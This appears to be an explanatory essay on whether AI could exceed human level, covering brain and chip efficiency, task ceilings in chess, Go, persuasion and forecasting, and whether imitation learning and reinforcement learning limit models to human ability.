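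Carlsmith concludes that, with the right software, 10^15 FLOP per second would probably be enough to match the brain, and he sees an under 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10^21. He warns that neuroscientists have no consensus, and that the experts willing to talk to him may have favoured low figures. The estimates also leave out memory, which can be the tighter constraint. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated the brain on a computer without enough memory to store all the synapses, so his program had to regenerate them at every step.

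A brain that did the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second on 20 watts would use 2 × 10^-14 joules per operation. Nvidia rates its B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, at about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,000 watts, or 4.4 × 10^-13 joules per operation. The brain would then be about 22 times as efficient as the chip. At the top of Carlsmith's main range, the brain would be more than 2,000 times as efficient, but at the bottom the chip would be over four times as efficient as the brain. So the brain is probably more efficient, and its advantage may be larger in practice because chips seldom reach their rated speed.

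### Is the brain close to the best possible efficiency?

On these figures, the brain uses enough energy per operation to erase about seven million bits. Cannell argues that the brain is still within about a factor of ten of the best energy efficiency that any conventional computer of its size could achieve, even though this figure makes it look very wasteful.

Cannell makes three main points about energy. First, Landauer's minimum applies to an erasure that may take forever or fail half the time, and a fast, reliable one needs up to about 50 times as much energy. Second, signals lose energy along every nanometre of wire, and the brain has so much wiring that moving information around it would take up to about a watt even with the best wires. Third, a synapse does more than flip a switch, because it multiplies a signal by a stored strength and has to adjust that strength during learning. He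 estimates that multiplying to 8-bit precision with a continuously varying signal takes about 100,000 electrons or ions, which adds 0.1 to 1 watt across the brain. His total is not far below the roughly 10 watts he thinks the brain uses.

Cannell explains the brain's slowness in the same way. Energy use rises with speed, so the same brain would need about 10 kilowatts to run a thousand times faster and about 10 megawatts to run a million times faster. When energy is limited, a designer has to choose between a fast machine with little memory and a slow one with a lot. Cannell thinks the slow one is better for learning, because a learner has to store what it has experienced.

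The essay led to a long public argument and a small prize for the best criticism. The most direct reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, argues that Cannell mistakes engineering difficulties for physical limits. A circuit can use extra energy to hold a bit reliably and then recover most of that energy, so reliability doesn't raise the physical minimum. A digital 8-bit multiplication needs at least about 0.3 electronvolts (a very small unit of energy), while Cannell's method implies about 6,000. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell answered that he meant only conventional computers, which don't recover their energy, and conceded that he should have said so consistently.

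Cannell's claim about wires held up less well. He treats a wire as a chain of tiny tiles, each of which uses energy to copy a bit to the next. The physicist Steven Byrnes replied, in a summary reproduced in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, that the voltage along a short wire rises everywhere at almost the same time, so there is nothing to copy from tile to tile. Another prizewinner calculated that an ordinary coaxial cable loses about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre as heat, about 1/200 of Cannell's lower bound of 10. Such a cable is too thick to use inside a chip, but it shows that the bound is not a law of physics. The organiser, who had been sympathetic to Cannell's ideas and had given a talk on them, concluded that the tile model was probably invalid, though he still found many of the points about design trade-offs sensible.

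Critics also doubted that synapses could be so efficient. In the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, one critic observed that a single pulse at a synapse releases around 10,000 signalling molecules and lets thousands of ions through the cell membrane, and the cell then has to pump them all back. Cannell said that precise multiplication and learning require many particles, but the critic replied that he had not explained why they require so many.

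The practical limits on chips remain uncertain. Epoch AI's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* models the standard kind of chip and finds that wiring alone could limit its efficiency to somewhere between 1.5 × 10^13 and 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP per joule. The B200 achieves about 2 × 10^12, and Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain implies 5 × 10^13. The comparison is rough because the operations differ in precision, but only pessimistic assumptions would keep chips from overtaking the brain in efficiency. Optical or superconducting connections might improve efficiency further, although Byrnes agrees with Cannell in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* that they are unlikely to remove most of the losses inside chips.

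AI could still exceed human level even if Cannell is right about efficiency. He was arguing that an AI could not quickly become vastly more capable on its existing hardware, and he accepts that digital minds could think much faster than people. A machine can also use more power than a brain. One participant in the prize discussion pointed out that a system using a thousand times as much would still cost less in electricity than a worker on the minimum wage. Cannell largely agreed, but calculated that all the world's power would support only about 250 million such systems at 20 kilowatts each. Energy efficiency therefore affects how many systems can run, and robots that carry their own batteries, more than it affects how capable any one system can be.

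### Does a machine have to copy the brain?

Kelly argues in The Technium that cost will limit any attempt to imitate human thought in another material. In theory, any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation given unlimited time and memory. Real computers have neither, so a process that runs well on one kind of hardware may be impractically slow on another. Kelly infers that only wet, brain-like tissue could think in a very human-like way. Such tissue would be very expensive to make, and the closer it came to a real brain, the more sensible it would be to "just make a human", which takes nine months.

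He is right that copying can take a lot of computing. The amount depends on how faithfully a machine has to imitate each neuron. The table gives Carlsmith's rough estimates of the computing needed to decide when 100 billion neurons fire, and the power that B200 chips would use to do it at their full rated speed.

| Model of each neuron | FLOP per second | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit, as in artificial neural networks | 10^13 | 4 watts |
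| Izhikevich's two-equation model | 10^15 | 440 watts |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes the ion channels | 10^17 | 44 kilowatts |
| Neural network trained to imitate a detailed neuron | 10^21 | 440 megawatts |
| Detailed model of a neuron and its branches | perhaps 10^24 | 440 gigawatts |

The most faithful copy would take a hundred billion times as much computing as the simplest. Cost might well keep machines below us if human-level thought depended on every detail of a neuron's branches, but Carlsmith thinks even the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than the brain's tasks require. Artificial networks with very simple units already do complex work, and engineers can change the rule that decides a unit's output without losing much performance. This suggests that the fine details of firing matter less than one might think.

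A machine doesn't have to imitate neurons to match their results. A pocket calculator multiplies large numbers faster and more accurately than any brain, with a tiny fraction of the parts. As Carlsmith says of his own estimates, the brain's way of doing a task may not be the most efficient, so we can infer from the brain that a certain amount of computing is enough, but not that it is necessary. Kelly compares AI with aircraft, whose fixed wings and propellers have no equivalent in nature, and says that thinking differently from humans will be AI's "chief asset". His cost argument is therefore about human-like thought. It would apply to a project that tried to reproduce a particular person's mind, but a company that wants a new drug or a working program has no reason to care whether the machine thinks like a human. Genewein and colleagues mention a case in which AI translated a 500,000-line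 program into another programming language in under two weeks, on ordinary chips.

A weaker version of Kelly's point about time holds. Some tasks suit the brain's hardware better than a chip's, particularly those that use a very large memory with little energy, and machines may continue to do these slowly or expensively. That would be a reason to expect machines' abilities to be uneven, but not to expect all of them to stop at the human level.

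### Limits that apply to any machine

Some limits apply to any mind, whatever it is made of. Genewein and colleagues list the speed of light, Landauer's limit, and other physical limits on how fast anything can compute and how much information can fit in a given space. Some problems would take any computer far too long to solve exactly, although an approximate answer is often good enough. There are also questions that no procedure can settle, for purely logical reasons.

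The pace of the outside world will probably limit machines sooner than any of these. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a biologist must still wait for its cell cultures to grow, unless it can simulate the cells accurately enough to skip the experiment. Measurements are also never perfectly precise or complete, which limits how well anyone can predict the weather or an economy. People face the same obstacles, so a machine could still outperform them by learning more from each experiment, but it could not avoid experiments altogether.

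Computers do not have to fit inside a skull or pass through a birth canal, they do not need food or age, and what one has learned can be copied to another. Their limits on signal speed, wiring, noise and working memory are much looser than the brain's. Energy still constrains them, and present machines probably use it less efficiently than the brain, but they can draw thousands of times more power. As far as anyone can tell, the physical limits on any machine are far above the human level. If AI does stop at that level, the cause will have to be something other than the hardware, such as the tasks themselves or the way people train it.

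## How much better than the best humans a task can be done

Physical limits allow machines to perform well above human level, but some tasks leave no room for improvement. For example, no one can do better at adding two numbers than getting the right answer every time. The gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance varies enormously across tasks.

### Board games

Most children can reach the ceiling at tic-tac-toe, where two careful players always draw. The best humans have come close to the ceiling at checkers. Marion Tinsley, probably the strongest player ever, lost fewer than ten games in a career of about 45 years. In 2007 the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his team proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, so even a perfect player could have gained very little against Tinsley. The ceiling argument holds only if the best humans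 are this close to the ceiling at virtually every important task.

Chess programs are far stronger than the best humans. Chess strength is measured in Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The highest human rating is 2,882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. Stockfish 17.1 was rated 3,792 in May in CCRL (2026), a list that volunteers compile by playing chess programs against each other. If the two scales matched, Carlsen at his best could expect about one draw and 99 losses in a hundred games. They don't match exactly, because programs earn these ratings against other programs, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

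A perfect chess player may be only slightly stronger than Stockfish, though hundreds of rating points above any human. Most experts believe that perfect chess is a draw, though nobody has proved it, so draws should become more common as players improve. Programs of every strength drew 46% of the nearly two million games on CCRL's list. In Schröder's *Diary STC rating list*, a January 2026 version of Stockfish drew 62% of 27,000 games against other programs, and 69% of those against Reckless, one of its closest rivals. The best programs also have similar ratings. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) shows the top ten within 58 points of each other at Fischer Random, a form of chess with a shuffled starting position. A perfect player that won one game in ten against Stockfish and drew the rest would be rated only 35 points higher.

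Go probably leaves more room to surpass the best humans. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. At that difference, a human would win fewer than one game in a thousand. Ke Jie, then the world's top player, lost 3–0 to an earlier version in 2017 and concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that a few months later AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke.

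Go players also measure strength by handicap, the number of extra stones the weaker player needs at the start to make the game even. FineArt, another Go program, gives professionals two stones in casual games and still wins about 90% of them, according to *go lives*. But Shin Jin-seo, one of the very best human players, reportedly beat the program KataGo 2–1 with the same handicap.

Nobody knows how many handicap stones a perfect player could give the best humans, because Go has about 10^170 legal positions, too many for any computer to work through. gennan, a contributor to a Go forum, assumed that perfect play would be barely two stones better than strong AI. In another forum discussion, *How much stronger can AI be?*, a player recalled Shin saying that he was three stones from perfect. These are guesses, but they suggest that a perfect player might give the best humans three or four stones.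 Researchers have also trained opponents that exploit weaknesses in the Go program KataGo and beat it in more than 97% of games, even when it looks some moves ahead.

### What Go players were missing

Professionals had played Go for centuries before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, in March 2016. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured how well professionals played between 1950 and 2021 in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*. They scored 5.8 million moves, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, they used the Go program KataGo to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move KataGo would have chosen. A move scored 100 if it was as good as KataGo's, and lost one point for each percentage point by which it lowered the chance of winning compared with KataGo's choice.

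The quality of play barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also departed from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game. Before AlphaGo, these new moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, the other moves improved by 0.60 points and the new ones by 1.11, which almost closed the gap.

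Several tests suggest that players did not improve only by memorising the program's moves. The roughly 60% of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice also improved. So did moves 21 to 50, by which point 99% of games had reached a sequence never seen before. Players also responded better when an opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would not help.

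*Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that makes it more likely that AI caused Go players' improvement. Players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The paper also describes a study by Choi and colleagues in which average move quality rose by about two percentage points in under two years and then levelled off. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

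Professional Go play had stayed flat for 65 years by 2015 because players were short of ideas, not because they were close to the best possible play. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* calls such ideas knowledge unique to machines, citing AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee, which astonished the commentators. Players learn from KataGo and their progress is also measured with it, so some of the gain could reflect its particular style of play. Still, a long plateau in human performance is poor evidence that a task has no room for improvement, because the plateau may end as soon as a person or a machine finds a better approach.

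### Persuasion

Board games have fixed rules and a clear winner, so they may be a poor guide to most human work. Persuasion is a more open-ended skill that people practise all their lives. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against increasingly skilled humans in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

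In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a randomly assigned persuader, and rated their agreement again. Participants were not told whether the persuader was a person or an AI. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in opinion with the change after a chat on a non-political subject.

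The human persuaders could win £1,000 for performing best, except for the randomly chosen laypeople, who competed for £10 bonuses. The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a four-round persuasion tournament. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best and were paid to research them for about eight hours. The canvassers were professional fundraisers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

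| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, debaters spent another eight hours with a tool that showed how far each of their earlier conversations had changed the participant's mind and what the AI would have written instead. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The most persuasive person among the laypeople and debaters was still an estimated 4 points behind the AI.

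In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the groups, persuasiveness correlated closely with the number of claims and less closely with the number of accurate claims.

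This makes the result weaker evidence about the quality of machine reasoning. Per word, the AI was only as persuasive as the best debaters. But a persuader's task is to change minds, and the AI was clearly superhuman at that in this setting, because anyone who wanted to win an argument would let it work at full speed.

The participants were paid volunteers talking by text to strangers. Experienced negotiators or politicians might be more persuasive than the people tested, especially face to face. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on new donations.

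### Weather, hard puzzles and lunch

Some tasks have limits because the world is hard to predict. Weather is chaotic, so tiny errors in measuring the atmosphere grow into large errors in the forecast. If the error doubled every two days, measuring twice as precisely would extend the forecast by only two days, and extending it by ten days would take 32 times the precision. Real forecasts are even harder to extend because errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in the 1960s that even extremely fine measurements would not extend daily forecasts beyond roughly two weeks.

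Conventional forecasts are useful up to about ten days ahead. Google DeepMind's GenCast, an AI model from 2024, forecasts 15 days ahead and was more accurate than the leading conventional system on most measures, though its accuracy also falls steadily the further ahead it forecasts. If Lorenz was about right about the limit on forecasting, AI can add days to the forecast but not months. Even with this limit, the best possible forecast is far better than that of a person without a computer, who can do little better than guess beyond a day or two. Organisations that forecast with supercomputers are much closer to the limit.

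People can be as hard to predict as the weather, and a prediction may change what they do. But Genewein and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell from general limits like these whether a particular achievement, such as curing ageing, is possible.

Another obstacle is the number of possibilities. A computer that found the shortest round trip through 20 cities by checking every route would have to compare about 60 million billion of them. At a billion a second, this would take nearly two years, and each additional city multiplies the work by 20 or more. Clever methods avoid most of the checking and can find the exact shortest route for some problems with tens of thousands of cities. For many larger problems, it is easy to find a route within a few percent of the shortest. That leaves little room for improvement, but even a few percent could be worth a lot to a company with 10,000 delivery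 vans.

Superhuman intelligence may be worth almost nothing for everyday choices, such as ordering lunch from a menu. A superintelligent adviser could design a better dish, but that would be a different task. Many tasks leave little room for improvement because somebody has already fixed the options. Nobody can fill in a form better than a clerk who fills it in correctly, though someone might find a way to do without the form.

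### When more attempts bring fewer improvements

Even without a fixed ceiling, improvements may become so rare that progress almost stops. A simple model shows how. Suppose people attempt a task repeatedly, and each attempt is an independent random draw from the same range of possible results. The first attempt sets a record automatically. The second has a one in two chance of beating it, and the third has a one in three chance of being the best so far, because any of the three is equally likely to be best. The expected number of records after n attempts is therefore

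1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n,

which is close to ln n + 0.58, where ln is the natural logarithm. A thousand attempts give about 7.5 records and a million give about 14.4. If humanity has already made a million attempts, a machine that made a billion could expect only about seven more records.

The size of the improvements depends on how the results are spread out, so we can't work it out by counting records. The next table compares three cases. In the first, every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely. In the second, scores follow a bell curve. In the third, extreme results are much more common, with one attempt in 100 scoring at least 10 and one in 10,000 scoring at least 100.

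| Attempts | Expected records | Best score, 0 to 100 | Best score, bell curve | Best score, extremes common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 91 | 1.5 standard deviations above average | about 3 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 99.9 | 3.2 | about 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | 99.9999 | 4.9 | about 1,000 |

In the first case, almost nothing is left to gain after a thousand attempts. In the third, the next thousandfold increase in attempts makes the best result about 30 times better, with only seven new records. If the results are inventions or drug candidates, the value of the best one may matter far more than how often the record is broken.

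Real tasks resemble the model when nobody learns from earlier attempts, such as when a laboratory screens random chemicals or a developer generates many answers from an unchanged AI model and keeps the best. They don't resemble it when each attempt builds on the last, or when a new method changes the range of likely results, as happened with Go players after 2016.

Some systems stop improving when they build on their own results. An optimising compiler rewrites a program to make it run faster, and it can do the same to its own code. The faster compiler can then do a little more optimisation on a second pass, but the gains soon stop. However, the compiler is a restricted case because it has to keep the program's behaviour exactly the same. A human programmer could replace the whole program with a better one.

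### How the scale changes the picture

Whether progress appears to slow down also depends on how we measure it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses Elo ratings as an example. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. If a chess program gains 100 Elo points every year, its rating rises linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent multiply by about 1.8 each year, and by more than 300 over ten years. We can't tell from the games whether Elo or the underlying measure of strength is the more natural scale.

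This weakens one of Kelly's arguments. In The Technium he says that the inputs to AI are growing exponentially but its intelligence is not. He quotes the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects each new level of ability to require exponentially more computation and complexity. Even if Kurzweil is right, the computation a new level requires doesn't determine how useful it is. A gain of 400 Elo points may take ten times as much computation as the one before, and still turn an evenly matched player into a ten-to-one favourite.

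How close a system seems to a ceiling also depends on how its performance is measured. A system that improves from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9% correct makes a tenth as many mistakes each time, even though its score rises by less and can't exceed 100%. Ord points out that the average time between failures could rise to infinity while the share of correct answers rose only to 100%. Even if a system never failed at those tasks, another could still do harder ones or use far less computing.

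Ord also distinguishes several kinds of ceiling that might stop AI from improving.

- Intelligence itself has limits. Even an ideal reasoner would have to do experiments, could lose a game that was stacked against it, and could not predict everything.
- Resources are limited. The solar system has only one star to power computers, and expanding to others would be slow.
- A type of hardware, such as silicon chips, may reach its best possible design well below what physics allows.
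- A type of algorithm may do the same. The best possible neural network could be much worse than the best possible program of another kind.
- Training data may lack the information needed for some skills, especially knowledge that people don't put into words.
- Progress may stall earlier still because the AI that is supposed to build its successors isn't good enough to do so.

Only the first of these follows from the tasks themselves. Of the others, the most obvious reason AI could stop near the human level is a lack of data that goes beyond human knowledge.

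### Are the dimensions of intelligence finite?

Kelly argues more broadly that reason is probably finite, because temperature, space, time and speed are all finite as far as science knows. On this basis, he suggests that humans may already be at or near the maximum.

His physics is debatable, since nobody knows whether space is finite, and even a finite limit could be far above human ability. Chess, for example, is finite, but the best possible play is at least 900 rating points above the best human's, if human and computer ratings are roughly comparable.

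Kelly's view that intelligence has many separate dimensions makes it less likely that humans are near its limits, as he suggests they may be. If there are hundreds of dimensions, each with its own limit, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for humans to be near the top of them all. We aren't in at least one, since, as Kelly notes, squirrels can remember where they buried several thousand acorns.

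Kelly has a better argument about combining abilities. Engineers can't make one design the best at everything, so he expects a general-purpose mind to lose to specialised ones. He notes that after 200 years of industry, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task, although for each task there is some machine that can.

The comparison with physical machines is a fair warning, but to be superhuman, a general AI only has to beat people, not every specialised machine. People face the same trade-off with a much smaller brain, and a general AI can also use specialised programs. In the persuasion experiments, the systems that beat champion debaters were general-purpose models instructed to provide information, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini.

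### Ability and its surroundings

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC benchmarks, argues that a better brain alone would achieve little more than a human one, because its surroundings would limit it. In his view, intelligence can't be separated from a body, an environment and a culture. A person who grew up without human contact would not develop normal human abilities, and a brilliant person born 10,000 years ago could not have discovered quantum mechanics. Most of what people can do comes from language, books, tools and institutions built up over generations. Chollet adds that science has progressed at a roughly steady pace despite an exponential increase in researchers and resources.

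The Go studies support much of this. Professionals had the same brains in 2018 as in 2015, but they played better because their surroundings now included a better teacher. Players in the Korean army, who lacked that teacher, didn't improve.

But machines found new ideas in Go, a game humans had studied for centuries, and AlphaGo Zero did so without learning from human games. The surroundings had therefore already allowed better play than humans had achieved. A better mind can also change its surroundings by designing instruments or inventing notation, much as people built the culture that Chollet describes. Chollet's evidence that science progresses steadily is subject to the problem of scale that Ord raises, because there is no agreed unit for a discovery.

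Ord explains that Chollet later defined intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, which separates what a system can do from how much data and computing it needed to learn to do it. By this definition, a model could know more than any human and still be less intelligent than one, if it needed far more examples to learn each skill. Such a model would depend heavily on the data available to it, which for most of today's language models has been mainly human writing.

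## Whether learning from people holds a machine at human level

Developers first train a language model to predict text that people wrote. Where people tend to make a certain mistake, the model scores best by predicting that mistake, so it seems to follow that a model can become at most as good as the people it learned from. Copying people would explain a limit at the human level, whereas a limit set by physics or the task itself would fall there only by coincidence.

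### What the training rewards

Developers split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next, so the penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 4.6 if it was 1%. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people write each token. If 70% of writers say that the capital of Australia is Canberra and 30% say Sydney, the best prediction gives the two cities those same probabilities. A model that writes by sampling from its predictions will then name Sydney 30% of the time.

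*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) turns the imitation argument into a short proof. It assumes that several experts contribute equally to the training data and that a model learns their combined behaviour perfectly. If the model then acts by sampling from that behaviour, its average score equals the average of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the best expert's score. With experts who score 50, 60 and 70, the model would score 60 on average.

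But predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. Suppose a web page says that 8,051 is 83 times 97. The author only had to multiply two prime numbers, but a model predicting the text from left to right gets 8,051 first and has to find its factors, which is harder. If the primes had several hundred digits each, nobody knows how to do this in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. A scientist writing up an experiment also already knows the result, while a model that has read only the description of the method has to work it out. Yudkowsky has argued from examples like these that the skill needed to predict text is not capped at human level. A single model also has to predict chemists, lawyers and programmers, which takes a wider range of expertise than any one author has.

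However, a task that rewards superhuman skill may not produce it. A model that can't factor a number can spread its probabilities over many candidates and score worse. A model may also have skill that it doesn't show. A perfect predictor asked to continue a beginner's chess game will play like a beginner, however well it understands the position. Text prediction therefore allows a model to become better than the people who wrote its training text, but developers need some other method to make sure that it does and that it uses the ability.

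### Chess models that beat their teachers

The simplest such method is to change the temperature, a setting that controls how the model picks from its own predictions. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each option with the probability it predicts for that option. As the temperature falls towards zero, the model picks the most likely option almost every time, which amounts to taking a vote among the people it learned from.

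In a hypothetical example, three players each contribute a third of the training games. The table shows what the players play in four positions, and what the model plays if it always picks the most common move.

| Position | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best move | best move | blunder | best move |
| 2 | best move | blunder | best move | best move |
| 3 | blunder | best move | best move | best move |
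| 4 | falls into a trap | falls into the same trap | best move | falls into the trap |

In the first three positions, each player finds the best move twice. The model finds it all three times because only one player goes wrong in each position and the other two outvote that player. In position 4, Ana and Ben make the same mistake and outvote Cleo. The model gets three of the four positions right, which is no better than Cleo. The method depends on people's errors being independent. If all three players had missed the best move, the model would have had no example of it to choose.

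Zhang and colleagues tested this with real games from the website Lichess. They trained three small models only on games between players rated below 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The training data contained the moves as text and the result of each game, but no description of the rules or the board. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish at low settings.

The models that learned from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature near zero. Most of the gain came from a few positions. Choosing the most likely move raised the weakest model's chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by over 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that voting removes occasional blunders.

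The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these players were too alike, and found that they did choose less varied moves in the same positions. Frequent blunders may explain most of the gap between players rated 1000 and 1500, but they don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. Removing careless mistakes lets a model make better use of what the group already knows, and Zhang and colleagues say their results are no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. The results do show that a pure imitator can outplay everyone it imitates, so the simplest imitation argument is wrong. But 1500 is an ordinary amateur's rating, and the best players already make few careless mistakes, so voting would add much less to their play.

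### Learning without examples

AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero used no human games and started with the rules and random moves.

AlphaGo Zero's neural network looked at a position, suggested promising moves and estimated the chance of winning. A search program used those suggestions to look several moves ahead, and usually found a better move than the network's first guess. AlphaGo Zero played whole games against itself this way. The training algorithm then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the winner of each game, so the next search started from better suggestions. In effect, AlphaGo Zero imitated a slightly stronger version of itself, and this version kept improving. A similar network that DeepMind trained on games between people was better at predicting human moves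 but worse at playing Go.

A machine that can learn without human examples is therefore not limited by them. But Go suits this method unusually well. Its rules determine the result of every move and who wins, so a computer can generate as many games as it needs. An online essay, *Limits to Learning*, accepts that AlphaGo Zero overtook centuries of human experience within days, and attributes this to the unlimited data. Data from the real world is limited. Testing a rocket design, for example, means building rockets and watching some of them fail. The essay grants that a machine could be more intelligent than a person, but argues that a shortage of experience would limit it much as it limits us.

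Language is also harder to explore than Go. A Go player chooses from at most 361 moves, whereas a language model typically chooses each token from 100,000 or more, and an answer may run to thousands of tokens. A model that started by writing at random would almost never produce a correct proof, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. Developers therefore start with a base model, which has already learned to predict human text, and train it further.

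In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem many times, and a program checks each attempt. In mathematics the program compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code against a set of tests. A correct attempt scores 1 and an incorrect one 0. A common algorithm, GRPO, then rates each attempt against the others in its group:

(score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores.

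If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets a score of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The algorithm makes the successful answers more likely and the failed ones less likely. No person has to show the model how to solve the problem, so the method doesn't limit the model to human ways of solving it.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model anything new. The alternative is that the base model could already solve the problems occasionally, and training only makes it do so more often. To tell these apart, they use a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of at least one success is

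1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Researchers estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, by drawing n answers, counting the c correct ones, and computing 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The score for a single attempt shows how reliable a model is, while the score for hundreds of attempts shows roughly which problems it can solve at all.

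In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions further trained by reinforcement learning, using problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The further-trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The table shows the results for a model with seven billion adjustable values on 821 hard mathematics problems.

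| Reinforcement learning | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the score for one attempt while slightly reducing the range of problems the model could solve. On a 30-problem competition paper, a base model solved 23 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's wider range. Yue and colleagues read its correct answers to six of the hardest problems, and for five of those problems they found at least one answer with valid reasoning. The base models also assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what current methods can achieve, though they think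 better exploration or longer interaction with an environment might overcome this limit.

The scoring formula helps explain the result. If every attempt at a problem fails, every score equals the group average, so every rating is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a formal proof that no algorithm of this kind can make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer, but it describes the wider dispute as unresolved.

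The replies mostly look for ways to train a model on problems it never solves at first. An early one, ProRL, trained a model for much longer than usual and reported gains on letter puzzles where the base model did badly. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) set up a cleaner test in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They turned an old video game about sorting robots into a programming puzzle with a newly invented language, so that no model could have seen it in training. Their base model failed every puzzle in one family even with 128 attempts, and ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help. They then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, before switching back to all-or-nothing scoring. For about 450 steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose sharply, and by the end it solved all of them.

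Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, added a teacher to reinforcement learning. In each of three rounds, they picked about 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve, trained it on the teacher's worked solutions, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, ordinary training lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points, while training with the teacher raised it by 9.8 points. This leaves open how the strongest model in the world would improve, because it has no stronger teacher.

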